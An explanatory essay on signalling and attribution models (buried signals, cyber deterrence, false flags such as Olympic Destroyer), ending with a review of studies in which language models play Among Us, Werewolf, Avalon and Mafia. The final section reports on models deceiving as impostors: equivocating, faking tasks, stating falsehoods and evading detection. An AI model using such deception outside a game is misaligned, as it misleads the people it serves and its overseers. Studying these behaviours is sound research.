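4. A clear signal is worth the cost for medium senders: W × w ≥ c

In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations, half the receivers were strong, signals cost 1, and buried ones came to light a third of the time. High senders gained 12 from a strong receiver and 3 from a weak one, and medium senders gained 4 from either. The expected payoffs in this equilibrium are:

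| Sender | Clear signal | Buried signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A high sender that buries the signal loses two-thirds of the weak receivers but gains a third of the strong ones, and it values a strong receiver four times as much as a weak one. A medium sender values both equally, so it would lose more than it gained by burying the signal.

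With these payoffs, the equilibrium works only if r is between 0.2 and 0.5, because below that range too few strong receivers find out, and above it medium senders would start burying their signals too. Complete secrecy would defeat the purpose, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that donations are rarely fully anonymous, since the recipient or close friends often know. When they let senders choose how deeply to bury a signal, high senders learned to bury it only deeply enough to distinguish themselves from medium senders.

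Burying a signal can also benefit the sender if the best senders' deeds are more likely to be discovered anyway. The game then resembles older models of counter-signalling, in which people of high standing skip a signal because others will learn their quality without it. Those models don't explain why anyone would go to the trouble of sending a signal and then hide it.

Quillien objects that the original equilibrium always includes people who brag, whereas in many communities nearly everyone is modest. He found another equilibrium in which both high and medium senders bury their signals. Suppose 30 per cent of senders are high and 40 per cent medium, and buried signals are discovered 80 per cent of the time for high senders and 40 per cent for medium ones. If all high and medium senders signalled clearly, 43 per cent of signals would come from high senders. If they all buried their signals,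 60 per cent of those discovered would come from high senders (0.24 out of 0.40). In his version, strong receivers gain as much from a high sender as they lose from a medium one, so they accept buried signals and reject clear ones.

If people never reveal a deed by accident, random changes in receivers' behaviour can disturb this equilibrium. In simulations under the conditions that favour it, an average of 93 per cent of high senders and 87 per cent of medium ones still buried their signals. The equilibrium becomes stable if people sometimes make such mistakes.

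If Cara finds out that a flatmate scrubbed the fridge and kept quiet about it, she can be sure in Hoffman and colleagues' equilibrium that the flatmate is of the high type. In Quillien's model, the flatmate's modesty only makes this more likely. Both papers rely on mathematics and simulation, so neither shows that real donors reason this way or that selection has shaped their habits accordingly. Some donors may stay anonymous to avoid further requests for money, although Hoffman and colleagues note that this wouldn't explain why people consider anonymous donors more virtuous.

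## Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Suppose Cara can also punish whoever took the snack by leaving them out of Sunday dinner, and both flatmates know how she decides whom to suspect. Each will then weigh the snack against the risk of losing dinner. Cara can deter them without being certain who did it, because a culprit can't count on escaping suspicion. Lin (2016) argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that hackers can be deterred for the same reason, since they can't be sure their identity will stay hidden.

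Uncertainty also links suspects who have nothing to do with each other. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this effect among states that hack one another.

### The model and its three errors

The model has several suspects and one investigator, whom Baliga and colleagues call the defender.

1. With probability γ, one suspect, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. Only that suspect knows how much they would gain.
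2. The suspect attacks or holds back.
3. The investigator receives a signal, which stands for everything she can observe, such as the location of the servers or the style of the code. One possible signal is "business as usual".
4. She decides, separately for each suspect, whether to retaliate.

A suspect loses 1 if the investigator retaliates against him, and the suspects' gains are measured on the same scale. The investigator loses a fixed amount if she is attacked. She gains y from retaliating against the culprit and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent suspect, where y is below 1 and known only to her. Since y − 1 is negative, she wants to retaliate only against the culprit.

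Her signal can mislead her in three ways:

- **False alarm.** She perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. The "attackers" were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to run a test.
- **Missed detection.** She doesn't notice a real attack. While Stuxnet was damaging their centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage from within.
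- **Misidentification.** She notices the attack but suspects the wrong party. In 1998 US investigators traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

After a signal, the investigator uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that suspect i attacked:

suspicion of i = γ × pᵢ × πᵢ / [n × π₀ + γ × sum over all suspects j of pⱼ × (πⱼ − π₀)]

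Here n is the number of suspects and pᵢ is the probability that suspect i attacks when given the opportunity. The probability of this signal is πᵢ if i attacked and π₀ if nobody did.

Suppose one of Cara's two flatmates gets a chance at the fridge every evening, so γ is 1, and each takes the snack half the time when they have the chance. Cara always notices a theft, but on 20 per cent of the other evenings she forgets that she ate the snack herself. When she thinks there has been a theft, her suspicion of each flatmate is 0.5 / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 0.42. The remaining 0.17 is the chance that it was a false alarm.

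Both sides then follow cutoff rules. The investigator retaliates against a suspect if y is greater than the chance she thinks there is that the suspect is innocent. If y is 0.3, she has to be more than 70 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty. A suspect attacks if the gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises the chance of retaliation. Only the increase matters, because false alarms can bring retaliation on a suspect who did nothing.

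### Hiding behind a more aggressive suspect

Now suppose that Cara always notices a theft, never has a false alarm, and finds no crumbs or other clues about who did it. Each flatmate's gain from the snack varies from evening to evening and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as is Cara's gain from punishing the culprit.

Without clues, Cara's suspicion of Ana is Ana's share of the thefts, pA / (pA + pB). Because Cara's gain is spread evenly between 0 and 1, she punishes each flatmate with a probability equal to her suspicion of them. A flatmate therefore takes the snack whenever their own gain exceeds that suspicion. The two flatmates are alike, so Cara's suspicion of each is 0.5, and each takes the snack at half of their opportunities.

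Then Ana develops a taste for Cara's snacks, and her gain now lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Let s be Cara's suspicion of Ana. Ana takes the snack with probability 1.5 − s. Cara's suspicion of Ben is 1 − s, so he takes it with probability s. The two probabilities add up to 1.5, and s must equal Ana's share of them:

s = (1.5 − s) / 1.5, which gives s = 0.6

| | Ana, before | Ben, before | Ana, after | Ben, after |
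|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara's suspicion after a theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of taking the snack when alone with it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Ben now steals more often, although nothing about him has changed. Ana's new appetite has drawn suspicion away from him, so each theft is less risky.

Cara now punishes Ben on 30 per cent of evenings, up from 25, because there are more thefts and she sometimes punishes him for Ana's. But he can't prevent those mistakes by behaving well. His choice depends only on how much his own theft adds to his risk of punishment, and that has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

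The same adjustment restrains Ana. If Cara went on punishing each flatmate after half of the thefts, Ana would steal at every opportunity and Ben at half of his. Baliga and colleagues prove that, if the evidence treats all suspects alike, the more aggressive ones attack more often but also hold out for larger gains, because they are under more suspicion. An investigator who ignores a less aggressive suspect stops deterring that suspect. If Cara blamed Ana for everything, Ben could steal every time. Baliga and colleagues criticize the US Department of Defense's 2018 strategy on these grounds, because it concentrated on China and Russia. They argue that other countries would feel freer to attack, and that those attacks would make China and Russia less suspect.

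### Why there is only one equilibrium

If one suspect's attacks encourage another's, the same suspects might seem able to settle into either a peaceful pattern or a violent one. Some models of crime waves allow both outcomes, because more crime stretches the police and makes further crime safer.

Suspicion is different because it depends on relative rates. If Ana and Ben both double their thefts, Cara's suspicion of each stays the same when there are no false alarms. If there are false alarms, her suspicion of each rises because a given alarm is more likely to be real. In the example with false alarms, it would rise from 0.42 to 0.5.

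The proof uses this fact. Suppose there were two equilibria, and pick the suspect whose attack probability rises by the largest proportion from the first to the second. After every signal, the investigator thinks this suspect is at least as likely to be guilty in the second equilibrium as in the first, and so retaliates against them at least as often. That gives the suspect no reason to attack more, so the two equilibria must be the same.

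### When better attribution leads to more attacks

One would expect better evidence to strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that this depends on which error it reduces.

| Change in the investigator's evidence | Attacks |
|---|---|
| She detects more attacks, and they point only to the real culprit | Fall or stay the same |
| She misses attacks that she used to detect but couldn't trace well enough to retaliate | Fall or stay the same |
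| She has fewer false alarms | Fall or stay the same |
| She detects more attacks and identifies culprits as well as before | Fall or stay the same |
| She detects more attacks that are hard to trace | Can rise |
| She splits a clue that already led to retaliation into a stronger and a weaker one | Can rise |

The second row is surprising. Detecting an attack that she can't trace can leave her worse off, because it lowers her suspicion of other suspects whose attacks look similar.

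For the fifth row, Baliga and colleagues imagine that Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who did it. At first, one signal usually means Israel attacked, and a second can only mean Saudi Arabia did. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. Iran then starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks produce the second signal.

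That signal no longer proves Saudi guilt. When Iran sees it, its suspicion of Saudi Arabia is now 38 per cent instead of 100, so Iran stops retaliating and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks then make the first signal weaker evidence against Israel, lowering Iran's suspicion of Israel from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating after that signal too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

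The last row applies even with one suspect. In another of their examples, the United States sees a suspicious signal 75 per cent of the time when North Korea attacks and 25 per cent of the time when it has the opportunity but doesn't attack, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The United States needs to be 50 per cent sure before it retaliates. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at 25 per cent of its opportunities, and a suspicious signal then leaves the United States exactly 50 per cent sure.

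American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it after a quarter of all attacks. The snippet makes them certain of the culprit, but seeing the suspicious signal without it leaves them less sure than before, because the ratio has dropped from 3 to 2. North Korea can now attack a third of the time before the weaker signal makes retaliation worthwhile. Certain retaliation after a quarter of the attacks doesn't make up for the extra attacks, provided that an attack harms the United States more than a correct retaliation helps it.

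Both examples assume that suspects know how good the investigator's evidence is. If she improves it in secret, she can only gain.

In the model, a greater willingness to retaliate never leads anyone to attack more. This gives some support to the Stimson Center (2025), which argues that deterring cyberattacks depends mainly on political resolve rather than technology. But a government that retaliates more readily will also hit more innocent parties if its evidence stays the same.

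### Committing to a response in advance

Once somebody has taken the snack, Cara can't undo it, so she punishes only if she is sure enough of who did it. She could do better by announcing a rule beforehand and sticking to it.

Suppose Cara vows to punish both flatmates after any theft. In the original case, where each gains between 0 and 1 from stealing, the punishment outweighs anything a thief could gain, so nobody steals and Cara never has to punish anyone. The rule works badly if Ana gains between 0.5 and 1.5. She still steals at half of her opportunities, and each time Cara has to punish Ben as well, even though she knows he is innocent. False alarms would also make her punish both flatmates when nobody has stolen anything.

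Baliga and colleagues prove that the best commitment never makes any suspect attack more often, but it does not require harsher retaliation after every signal. In their example, a suspect gets an opportunity to attack half the time. The investigator can see a strong signal of an attack or an intermediate signal that is equally likely with or without an attack.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
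|---|---|---|
| Attacks, as a share of opportunities | 100% | 50% |
| Retaliation after the intermediate signal | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after the strong signal | 50% | 75% |

If the investigator cannot commit to a retaliation policy in advance, she sometimes retaliates after the intermediate signal because attacks are so common. This does not deter the suspect, who is as likely to trigger that signal by holding back as by attacking. Commitment lets the investigator concentrate retaliation on the signals where it affects the suspect's decision.

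The same logic applies to choosing whom to threaten. The most aggressive suspect may attack regardless, so an additional threat achieves more against a suspect who is close to undecided and whose attacks are easy to trace. Baliga and colleagues also warn against the proposal to hold governments responsible for every attack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and as deterrence improves, false alarms make up a larger share of apparent attacks.

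In the model, giving the investigator a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving her a milder one can. When she is unsure of the culprit, she will be tempted to use the milder weapon where she would otherwise have used the stronger one, and suspects anticipate this. Baliga and colleagues apply the result to the 2018 US policy that allowed a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack. They acknowledge that their model leaves out some of the main objections to the policy, such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

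### False flags

If suspicion is shared among suspects, a culprit can gain by directing more of it at somebody else, as Ben does when he frames Ana. To find out whom a culprit would do best to imitate, Baliga and colleagues let one suspect imitate the others. Other things being equal, this suspect more often imitates those who are more aggressive, or easier to imitate, detect or identify.

An imitator can attract less suspicion by copying a country whose attacks are easier to attribute, although one might expect it to hide behind somebody obscure. Suppose two countries each attack at half of their opportunities. The first country's attacks point to it 90 per cent of the time, and the second's point to it only 50 per cent of the time. An imitator attacks at 10 per cent of its opportunities, and its attacks point to the country it copies 80 per cent of the time. Leaving aside false alarms and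 stray clues, when a signal points to the copied country, the investigator's suspicion of the imitator is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45), or 0.15, if it copies the first country, and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.25), or 0.24, if it copies the second. Suspicion is lower in the first case because a larger share of the signals come from the copied country's own attacks.

Baliga and colleagues' main real-world example is the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), hackers broke into the Games' computers from December 2017 and released destructive software called Olympic Destroyer during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, disrupting thousands of machines. The department accuses officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and says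 their motive was that Russian athletes couldn't compete under their own flag because of a government-sponsored doping programme.

The culprits had left evidence pointing to others. According to the indictment, as reported by the law firm Alston & Bird, they wrote the code to look like the work of the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Baliga and colleagues add that the culprits used North Korean internet addresses. The UK Government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says they also tried to pass as Chinese hackers.

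The choice of North Korea fits the model, since it was already under suspicion for its attack on Sony and other operations. But it was also a natural suspect for any attack on an event in South Korea, so we can't tell from this case how much its record of hacking mattered.

On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the attack, The Washington Post reported that US officials blamed Russia rather than North Korea. When the department announced the charges in October 2020, assistant attorney general John Demers said that the attempt to blame North Korea for the attack had failed, according to SecureWorld. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted, so the attribution rests on the governments' evidence and the work of private researchers.

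A false flag can weaken deterrence even if nobody fully believes it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China partly because others have good reason to route their attacks through Chinese computers. Chinese hackers who are guilty can also plausibly deny an attack, because someone else could have imitated them.

### When the victim knows and says nothing

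An investigator who has identified the culprit still has to decide whether to say so. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) analyse this decision through a "blame game" in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. To blame here means to accuse publicly and accept the consequences, which is unrelated to the degree of blame that measures what an agent knew.

The game has one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, and invulnerable if not, for instance because the victim can't prove her case or has no suitable way to respond. The victim may or may not know which type she faces. She gains g if she blames a vulnerable attacker, but loses C if she blames an invulnerable one, because she looks powerless or provokes a reaction. If she says nothing, she loses n, for example through public anger.

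If she doesn't know the type and puts the probability of vulnerability at v, blaming brings v × g − (1 − v) × C on average and silence brings −n. She should therefore blame the attacker if

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the victim has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 3, she has to be more than 30 per cent sure. Edwards and colleagues call her confident if v, the probability she assigns to the attacker being vulnerable, is above this threshold.

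If she knows the attacker's type, she always blames a vulnerable attacker. She blames an invulnerable one only if silence would cost her more than a futile accusation. The possible outcomes are:

| | Victim knows the attacker's type | Victim doesn't know but is confident | Victim doesn't know and isn't confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable attacker | Attacks only if the gain exceeds the harm from blame; she then blames it | Attacks only if the gain exceeds the harm from blame; she then blames it | Attacks if it thinks she probably doesn't know; she tolerates it |
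| Invulnerable attacker | Attacks; she blames it only if silence costs more | Attacks; she blames it | Attacks; she tolerates it |

A victim can rationally tolerate an attack even when she knows who did it. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, Syria at first neither acknowledged the attack nor blamed Israel. Edwards and colleagues explain that Syria couldn't hurt Israel and would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and then done nothing. An outside observer therefore can't conclude from a victim's silence that she doesn't know who attacked her.

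The top right cell depends on what the attacker believes about the victim's knowledge. Suppose a vulnerable attacker gains 2 from an attack and loses 8 if the victim blames it. It will hold back if it thinks the probability that she knows its type is above 2/8, or 25 per cent. She is therefore safe even if she doesn't know its type, as long as the attacker thinks she is likely enough to know. This gives victims a reason to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks.

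Edwards and colleagues' results show that a vulnerable attacker who stands to lose more than it gains may attack an unsure victim but will leave a confident one alone. Their conclusion that a victim rarely benefits from improving her own attribution is therefore too strong in general, though it holds against an invulnerable attacker, who attacks regardless. They also say that peace would be more stable if both sides could trace attacks better.

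A third party can break the peace by attacking in a way that makes the victim blame her usual rival, who may then respond. But the prospect of wrongful blame can prevent attacks too. In 2008 Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, and Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for every attack from there. This gave Hamas a reason to restrain Islamic Jihad, and Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually done so.

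### Claims about one's own strength

Victims can also say how hard they would retaliate. These claims are difficult to check because a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon reveals the software flaw the weapon relies on, which others can then fix. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies whether these claims can still have an effect.

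In Welburn and colleagues' game, the defender is strong or weak and can claim to be either, and the claim doesn't directly affect her payoff. A single attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect alarm and decides whether to retaliate. The working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), proves that she can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim, one type of defender would do better by pretending to be the other. Claims can carry some information if weak defenders bluff only part of the time. Welburn and colleagues find cases in which this reduces attacks and benefits the defender, and others, which they call anti-deterrence, in which she benefits although attacks increase.

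To apply their formulas, suppose the alarm goes off after 90 per cent of attacks and on 10 per cent of other occasions, and the defender is strong with probability 0.2. She loses 1 if she is attacked. Correct retaliation recovers 0.95 of this if she is strong and 0.9 if she is weak, but she loses 1 if she retaliates by mistake. The attacker gains 1 from attacking, then loses 3 if a strong defender retaliates or 1.5 if a weak one does. If it didn't attack, it loses 1 from retaliation.

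| | Attacker ignores her claims | Claims carry some information |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defenders who claim to be strong | Makes no difference | 50% |
| Chance of attack after a claim of strength | 11% | 99% |
| Chance of attack after an admission of weakness | 11% | 11% |
| Chance of attack overall | 11% | 64% |
| Defender's average loss | 0.109 | 0.100 |

In the right-hand column, a defender who has claimed to be strong retaliates whether or not the alarm goes off. Holding back doesn't protect the attacker, so the attacker nearly always attacks. A defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back. The defender loses slightly less on average because she recovers most of the damage and seldom retaliates by mistake.

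Unlike Baliga and colleagues' model, this game can have several equilibria. In another equilibrium with the same numbers, the attacker ignores her claims and always attacks. Compared with that equilibrium, informative claims reduce attacks but slightly increase her loss. Whether her claims deter anyone therefore depends on what would have happened without them.

### Assumptions and evidence

Ben steals more after Ana's change of taste only because he knows about it, knows Cara has noticed, and expects her to revise her suspicions correctly. If he thinks Cara always suspects him and Ana equally, he will keep stealing at half of his opportunities. Rival intelligence agencies may have enough experience of each other to reach such an equilibrium, but new flatmates probably don't.

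Baliga and colleagues also assume that the suspects act independently and don't care about each other's attacks. Flatmates who agreed to take turns, or who wanted the same snack, would violate this. The model fixes each suspect in that role, whereas real states both attack and suffer attacks, so a mistaken retaliation could start a new conflict. It also assumes that the investigator always gains from punishing a known culprit. Edwards and colleagues drop that last assumption, but they consider only one attacker, so their model can't show how suspicion moves between suspects.

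Both papers illustrate their models with selected cases but don't test them on data. *A Bayesian game approach for node-based attribution defense against asymmetric information attacks* (2025), a more recent theoretical paper, models attribution and attackers' efforts to defeat it in networks of connected devices.

One could test the central result directly by looking for a country that suddenly became more aggressive and checking whether unrelated countries then attacked more. Records of real attacks are poorly suited to this because, if the other countries hid successfully behind the aggressive one, their additional attacks would be recorded as further aggression by that country. A laboratory experiment could avoid this problem because the researchers would know who had carried out each attack. They could raise one participant's reward for attacking, tell everyone about it, and see whether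 the others attacked more often.

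## Hidden-role games and how well AI systems play them

Hidden-role games come close to that experiment. The rules secretly assign some players to an opposing side, so researchers know who caused each harmful event but most players don't.

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves secretly choose a villager to kill each night, and by day the survivors argue and vote somebody out. In Avalon, small teams go on missions. Each member secretly plays a pass card or a fail card, and one fail card makes the mission fail. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen, and everyone meets to vote after somebody finds a body.

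These rules leave open only one of Cara's four questions, which is who did it. After a failed mission in Avalon, everybody knows that someone sabotaged it, that one fail card was enough, and that whoever played it did so deliberately. The culprits usually know each other from the start, while most honest players know only their own role.

### What a failed mission reveals

Suppose two of seven players, A to G, are saboteurs. There are 21 possible pairs, and each player belongs to 6 of them, so each is a saboteur with probability 6/21, or 0.29.

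A, B and C go on a mission, and it fails. This rules out the 6 pairs made up entirely of players who stayed behind, which leaves 15. A, B and C each belong to 6 of these, so the probability for each of them rises to 6/15, or 0.40. Each player who stayed behind belongs to only 3, so the probability for each of them falls to 3/15, or 0.20.

An onlooker would reach these figures. An honest player can also rule out every pair that includes herself, so players who saw the same failure draw different conclusions from it:

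| Who is judging | Each other mission member | Each other outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Honest mission member | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Honest outsider | 0.42 | 0.25 |

If A, D and E then go on a second mission and it also fails, 10 pairs remain. For the onlooker, the probability is now 0.60 for A, 0.30 each for B, C, D and E, and 0.10 each for F and G.

### Why a saboteur may let a mission succeed

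These calculations assume that a saboteur sabotages every mission she joins. If the honest players rely on this assumption, a successful first mission clears all three team members and raises the probability that each outsider is a saboteur to 0.50. A saboteur on the team can therefore clear herself by playing a pass card.

Honest players learn less from a successful mission if they expect saboteurs to sometimes withhold a fail card. If they think each saboteur plays a fail card only half the time, a success lowers each team member's probability of being a saboteur from 0.29 to 0.20, instead of to 0.

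The saboteur gives up a mission to keep this cover. The first side to win three missions wins the game, so she can let the first one succeed, but not one that would be the honest side's third. Team size matters too, because on a two-person mission an honest partner who sees a fail card knows exactly who played it. Like the hostile player in the identity concealment game, a saboteur can behave normally only until she has to act differently to win.

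### From deduction to game solving

Players can work out whom to suspect by counting pairs, but they also have to decide whom to send on missions and how to vote. DeepRole, a 2019 program by Serrino and co-authors, was an early attempt to do both in Avalon. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining game-theoretic reasoning with learned value estimates. A value estimate predicts how well a position is likely to turn out, so a program doesn't have to search every continuation to the end of the game.

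According to *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), learned systems of this kind had no theoretical guarantees and usually couldn't talk to other players. The paper defines optimal play for games in which players can talk. An ordinary equilibrium is too weak a standard because it can leave the honest team with a poor plan that its members could improve only by changing strategy together. The paper therefore looks for the honest team's best joint plan against saboteurs who know that plan and respond optimally.

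Saboteurs who know the honest players' plan can say anything an honest player would say. If the saboteurs had to commit to their strategy first, the honest players could agree on a passphrase the saboteurs didn't know, say it in the first round, and identify each other immediately.

Talk can still help the honest side. Carminati and colleagues first imagine a trusted mediator who talks to each player privately:

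1. Honest players tell the mediator everything they know.
2. The mediator recommends an action to every player, including the saboteurs, since it may not know who they are.
3. Honest players follow the recommendation.

Saboteurs can lie to the mediator, but they reveal themselves if they send a message that no honest player could send. The problem then becomes a two-player game between the mediator and the saboteurs, which a computer can solve efficiently. If the players have private channels and more than half of them are honest, they can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. The efficient method also assumes that the number of players is fixed and that the saboteurs coordinate perfectly.

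Carminati and colleagues used this approach to compute exact equilibria for Avalon with five and six players, although the game has more than 10^56 situations in which a player may have to make a decision. They note that the best communication in such games is likely to look like a cryptographic protocol, not ordinary language. Human players have no such protocol, so they argue instead. Experiments with language models study play through argument, and good results in them don't imply that the models are close to optimal.

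### How well language models hide

When models play the culprit, they seem to be vague more often than they lie outright. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, classified what the players said in meetings. Of the utterances it labelled deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2 per cent were false statements.

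Equivocation was more common in games where the players voted out more people, but it had no reliable link to winning. It is also unclear how much of it was strategic, because it dominated the classifications for crewmates as well as impostors. Llama 3.2 may talk vaguely in meetings whatever its role.

Text-only games also leave out players' physical actions. For *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where models that process images walk around, do tasks, kill and talk. Each match had two impostors and six crewmates. The impostors privately noted the purpose of their actions, which helped the researchers tell a faked task from aimless wandering.

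In the first 192 matches, which used GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Impostors win mainly by killing, and those who kill more often have more chances to kill unseen and flee, so these correlations are weaker evidence about deception than they might seem.

In a second experiment, 12 models played one another in 1,152 matches. Their win rates as impostors ranged from 36.5 to 70.8 per cent. The three most successful impostors faked tasks an average of 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. But that comparison involves only six models, and in the first experiment faking tasks had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). The most successful models also differed from one another in style. Gemini 3 Flash relied most on acting like a crewmate, and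 Kimi K2.5 relied most on false statements in meetings.

The software gave all of these agents a map with every player's last known position. In ten trial games where impostors had only their own first-person view, they didn't kill anyone. The experiment therefore shows how models deceive when software helps them navigate.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts from 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by humans, and asked it to name the two mafia members in each game. It named at least one in 52 per cent of the GPT-4o transcripts and 59 per cent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people.

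The evidence for this is thin. The human games had fewer players on average, so random guessing would have succeeded slightly more often in them, and adjusting for that reduces the gap from 6 percentage points to 4. The percentages also count most games several times, because the detector read each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on. By the fourth day, when only 9 games in one set and 8 in the other were still running, the order had reversed. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the humans' only 6, so the two sets of transcripts differ in much more than the quality of the lies. The detector was also a language model, which may miss things a human player would notice.

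### How well they detect

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) measure deception and its detection separately in *WOLF*. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who could check one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect one player. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

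About 72 per cent of the statements that players judged deceptive were deceptive by the speaker's own account. Players who accused at random would have done as well, because in the paper's counts about 72 per cent of all judgements concerned statements that the speaker had marked as deceptive. Villagers marked 71 per cent of their own statements as deceptive, often because they were being cautious, and werewolves marked 76 per cent.

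The players also suspected the doctor and the seer, who are on the honest side, more than the werewolves. Average suspicion was 61 per cent for the doctor, 55 for the seer, 53 for werewolves and 48 for villagers. The doctor and the seer have secrets to keep, and the other players seem to have mistaken their reticence for guilt. Suspicion of the seer fell from 57 to 49 per cent once the seer revealed what they knew.

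These numbers are only a rough guide. In the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of turns, which conflicts with the 76 per cent in the results. The breakdown by role also covers only 324 statements, or about ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game.

Newer models do better on a task that involves only detection. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 250 games of a simplified Avalon, each with three honest players and two saboteurs. Software generated the missions and votes, and language models wrote nearly all of the discussion. The detector takes the role of one honest player and must name both saboteurs among the other four. Random guessing succeeds one time in six.

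| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |

All of these models beat random guessing, which would solve about 4 of the 25 games. Their ranking is much less certain, because with so few games a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate from about 52 to 86 per cent.

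Detection is also fairly successful in a game that forbids lying. In *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), six players each receive a secret word. Five get the same word and the sixth, the spy, gets a different one, but nobody is told whether they are the spy. Each round, players describe their word truthfully and vote somebody out. The spy wins by surviving until two players are left. To blend in, she first has to work out from the others' descriptions that she is the spy.

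The players were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two models from Mistral. Spies that reasoned only from the descriptions won about 10 per cent of games. Those that first inferred each player's role won about 14 per cent, and those that also checked their reasoning with theorem-proving software won 17 per cent. If everybody voted at random, a spy would reach the last two in a third of games, so even the best spies were voted out more often than they would have been by chance.

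### Keeping track of beliefs

A model might detect better if it didn't have to keep all its suspicions in its head. Gao and colleagues tested this in 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, all played by the model deepseek-chat. A separate program tracked the probability of each role for each player. After a claim, a vote or a death, it adjusted the log-odds of each role by

weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source

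This resembles Bayes' rule in odds form, except that the researchers set the numbers by hand.

When all players could see their own tracker's beliefs, the good side won 39.0 per cent of 200 games, compared with 20.5 per cent of 200 matched games without them. The good side won 25.3 per cent of games when only it had the beliefs, and 31.3 per cent when only the werewolves had them. If the improvement came from honest players getting better at finding werewolves, we would expect the good side to win more often when only it had the beliefs.

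The players also seldom acted directly on the beliefs. They chose the tracker's top recommendation as their target only 21 per cent of the time, and prompting them to follow it more closely didn't improve results. One visible change was in how witches used their poison, which can kill one player. Without beliefs, witches used it in 29 games and hit a good player in 22 of them. With beliefs, they used it in 11 games and hit a good player in 4. They killed 7 werewolves in both cases, so the poison was used more accurately only because witches hit fewer good players. Gao and colleagues leave the cause of the higher win rate open.

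### Whether models deceive better than they detect

Researchers often claim that language models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Milkowski and Weninger cite an Among Us sandbox, published by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso in 2025, in which reasoning models were good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. The sandbox rates models with a "Deception Elo", named after the chess rating system. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that deception also improves faster than detection as models advance.

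Win rates alone don't show how well AI systems deceive, because the rules may favour one side. In *WOLF*, the werewolves won 70 of 100 games. But if werewolves killed a villager every night and the survivors voted someone out at random every day, two werewolves among eight players would win 77 per cent of games without lying. Three among nine, as in Gao and colleagues' games, would win 97 per cent.

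The table compares each study's investigators with random choices:

| Study | What the investigators must do | Random choices | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Win as villagers | 23% | 10%, with 20% undecided |
| Gao and colleagues, without beliefs | Win as the good side | 3% | 20.5% |
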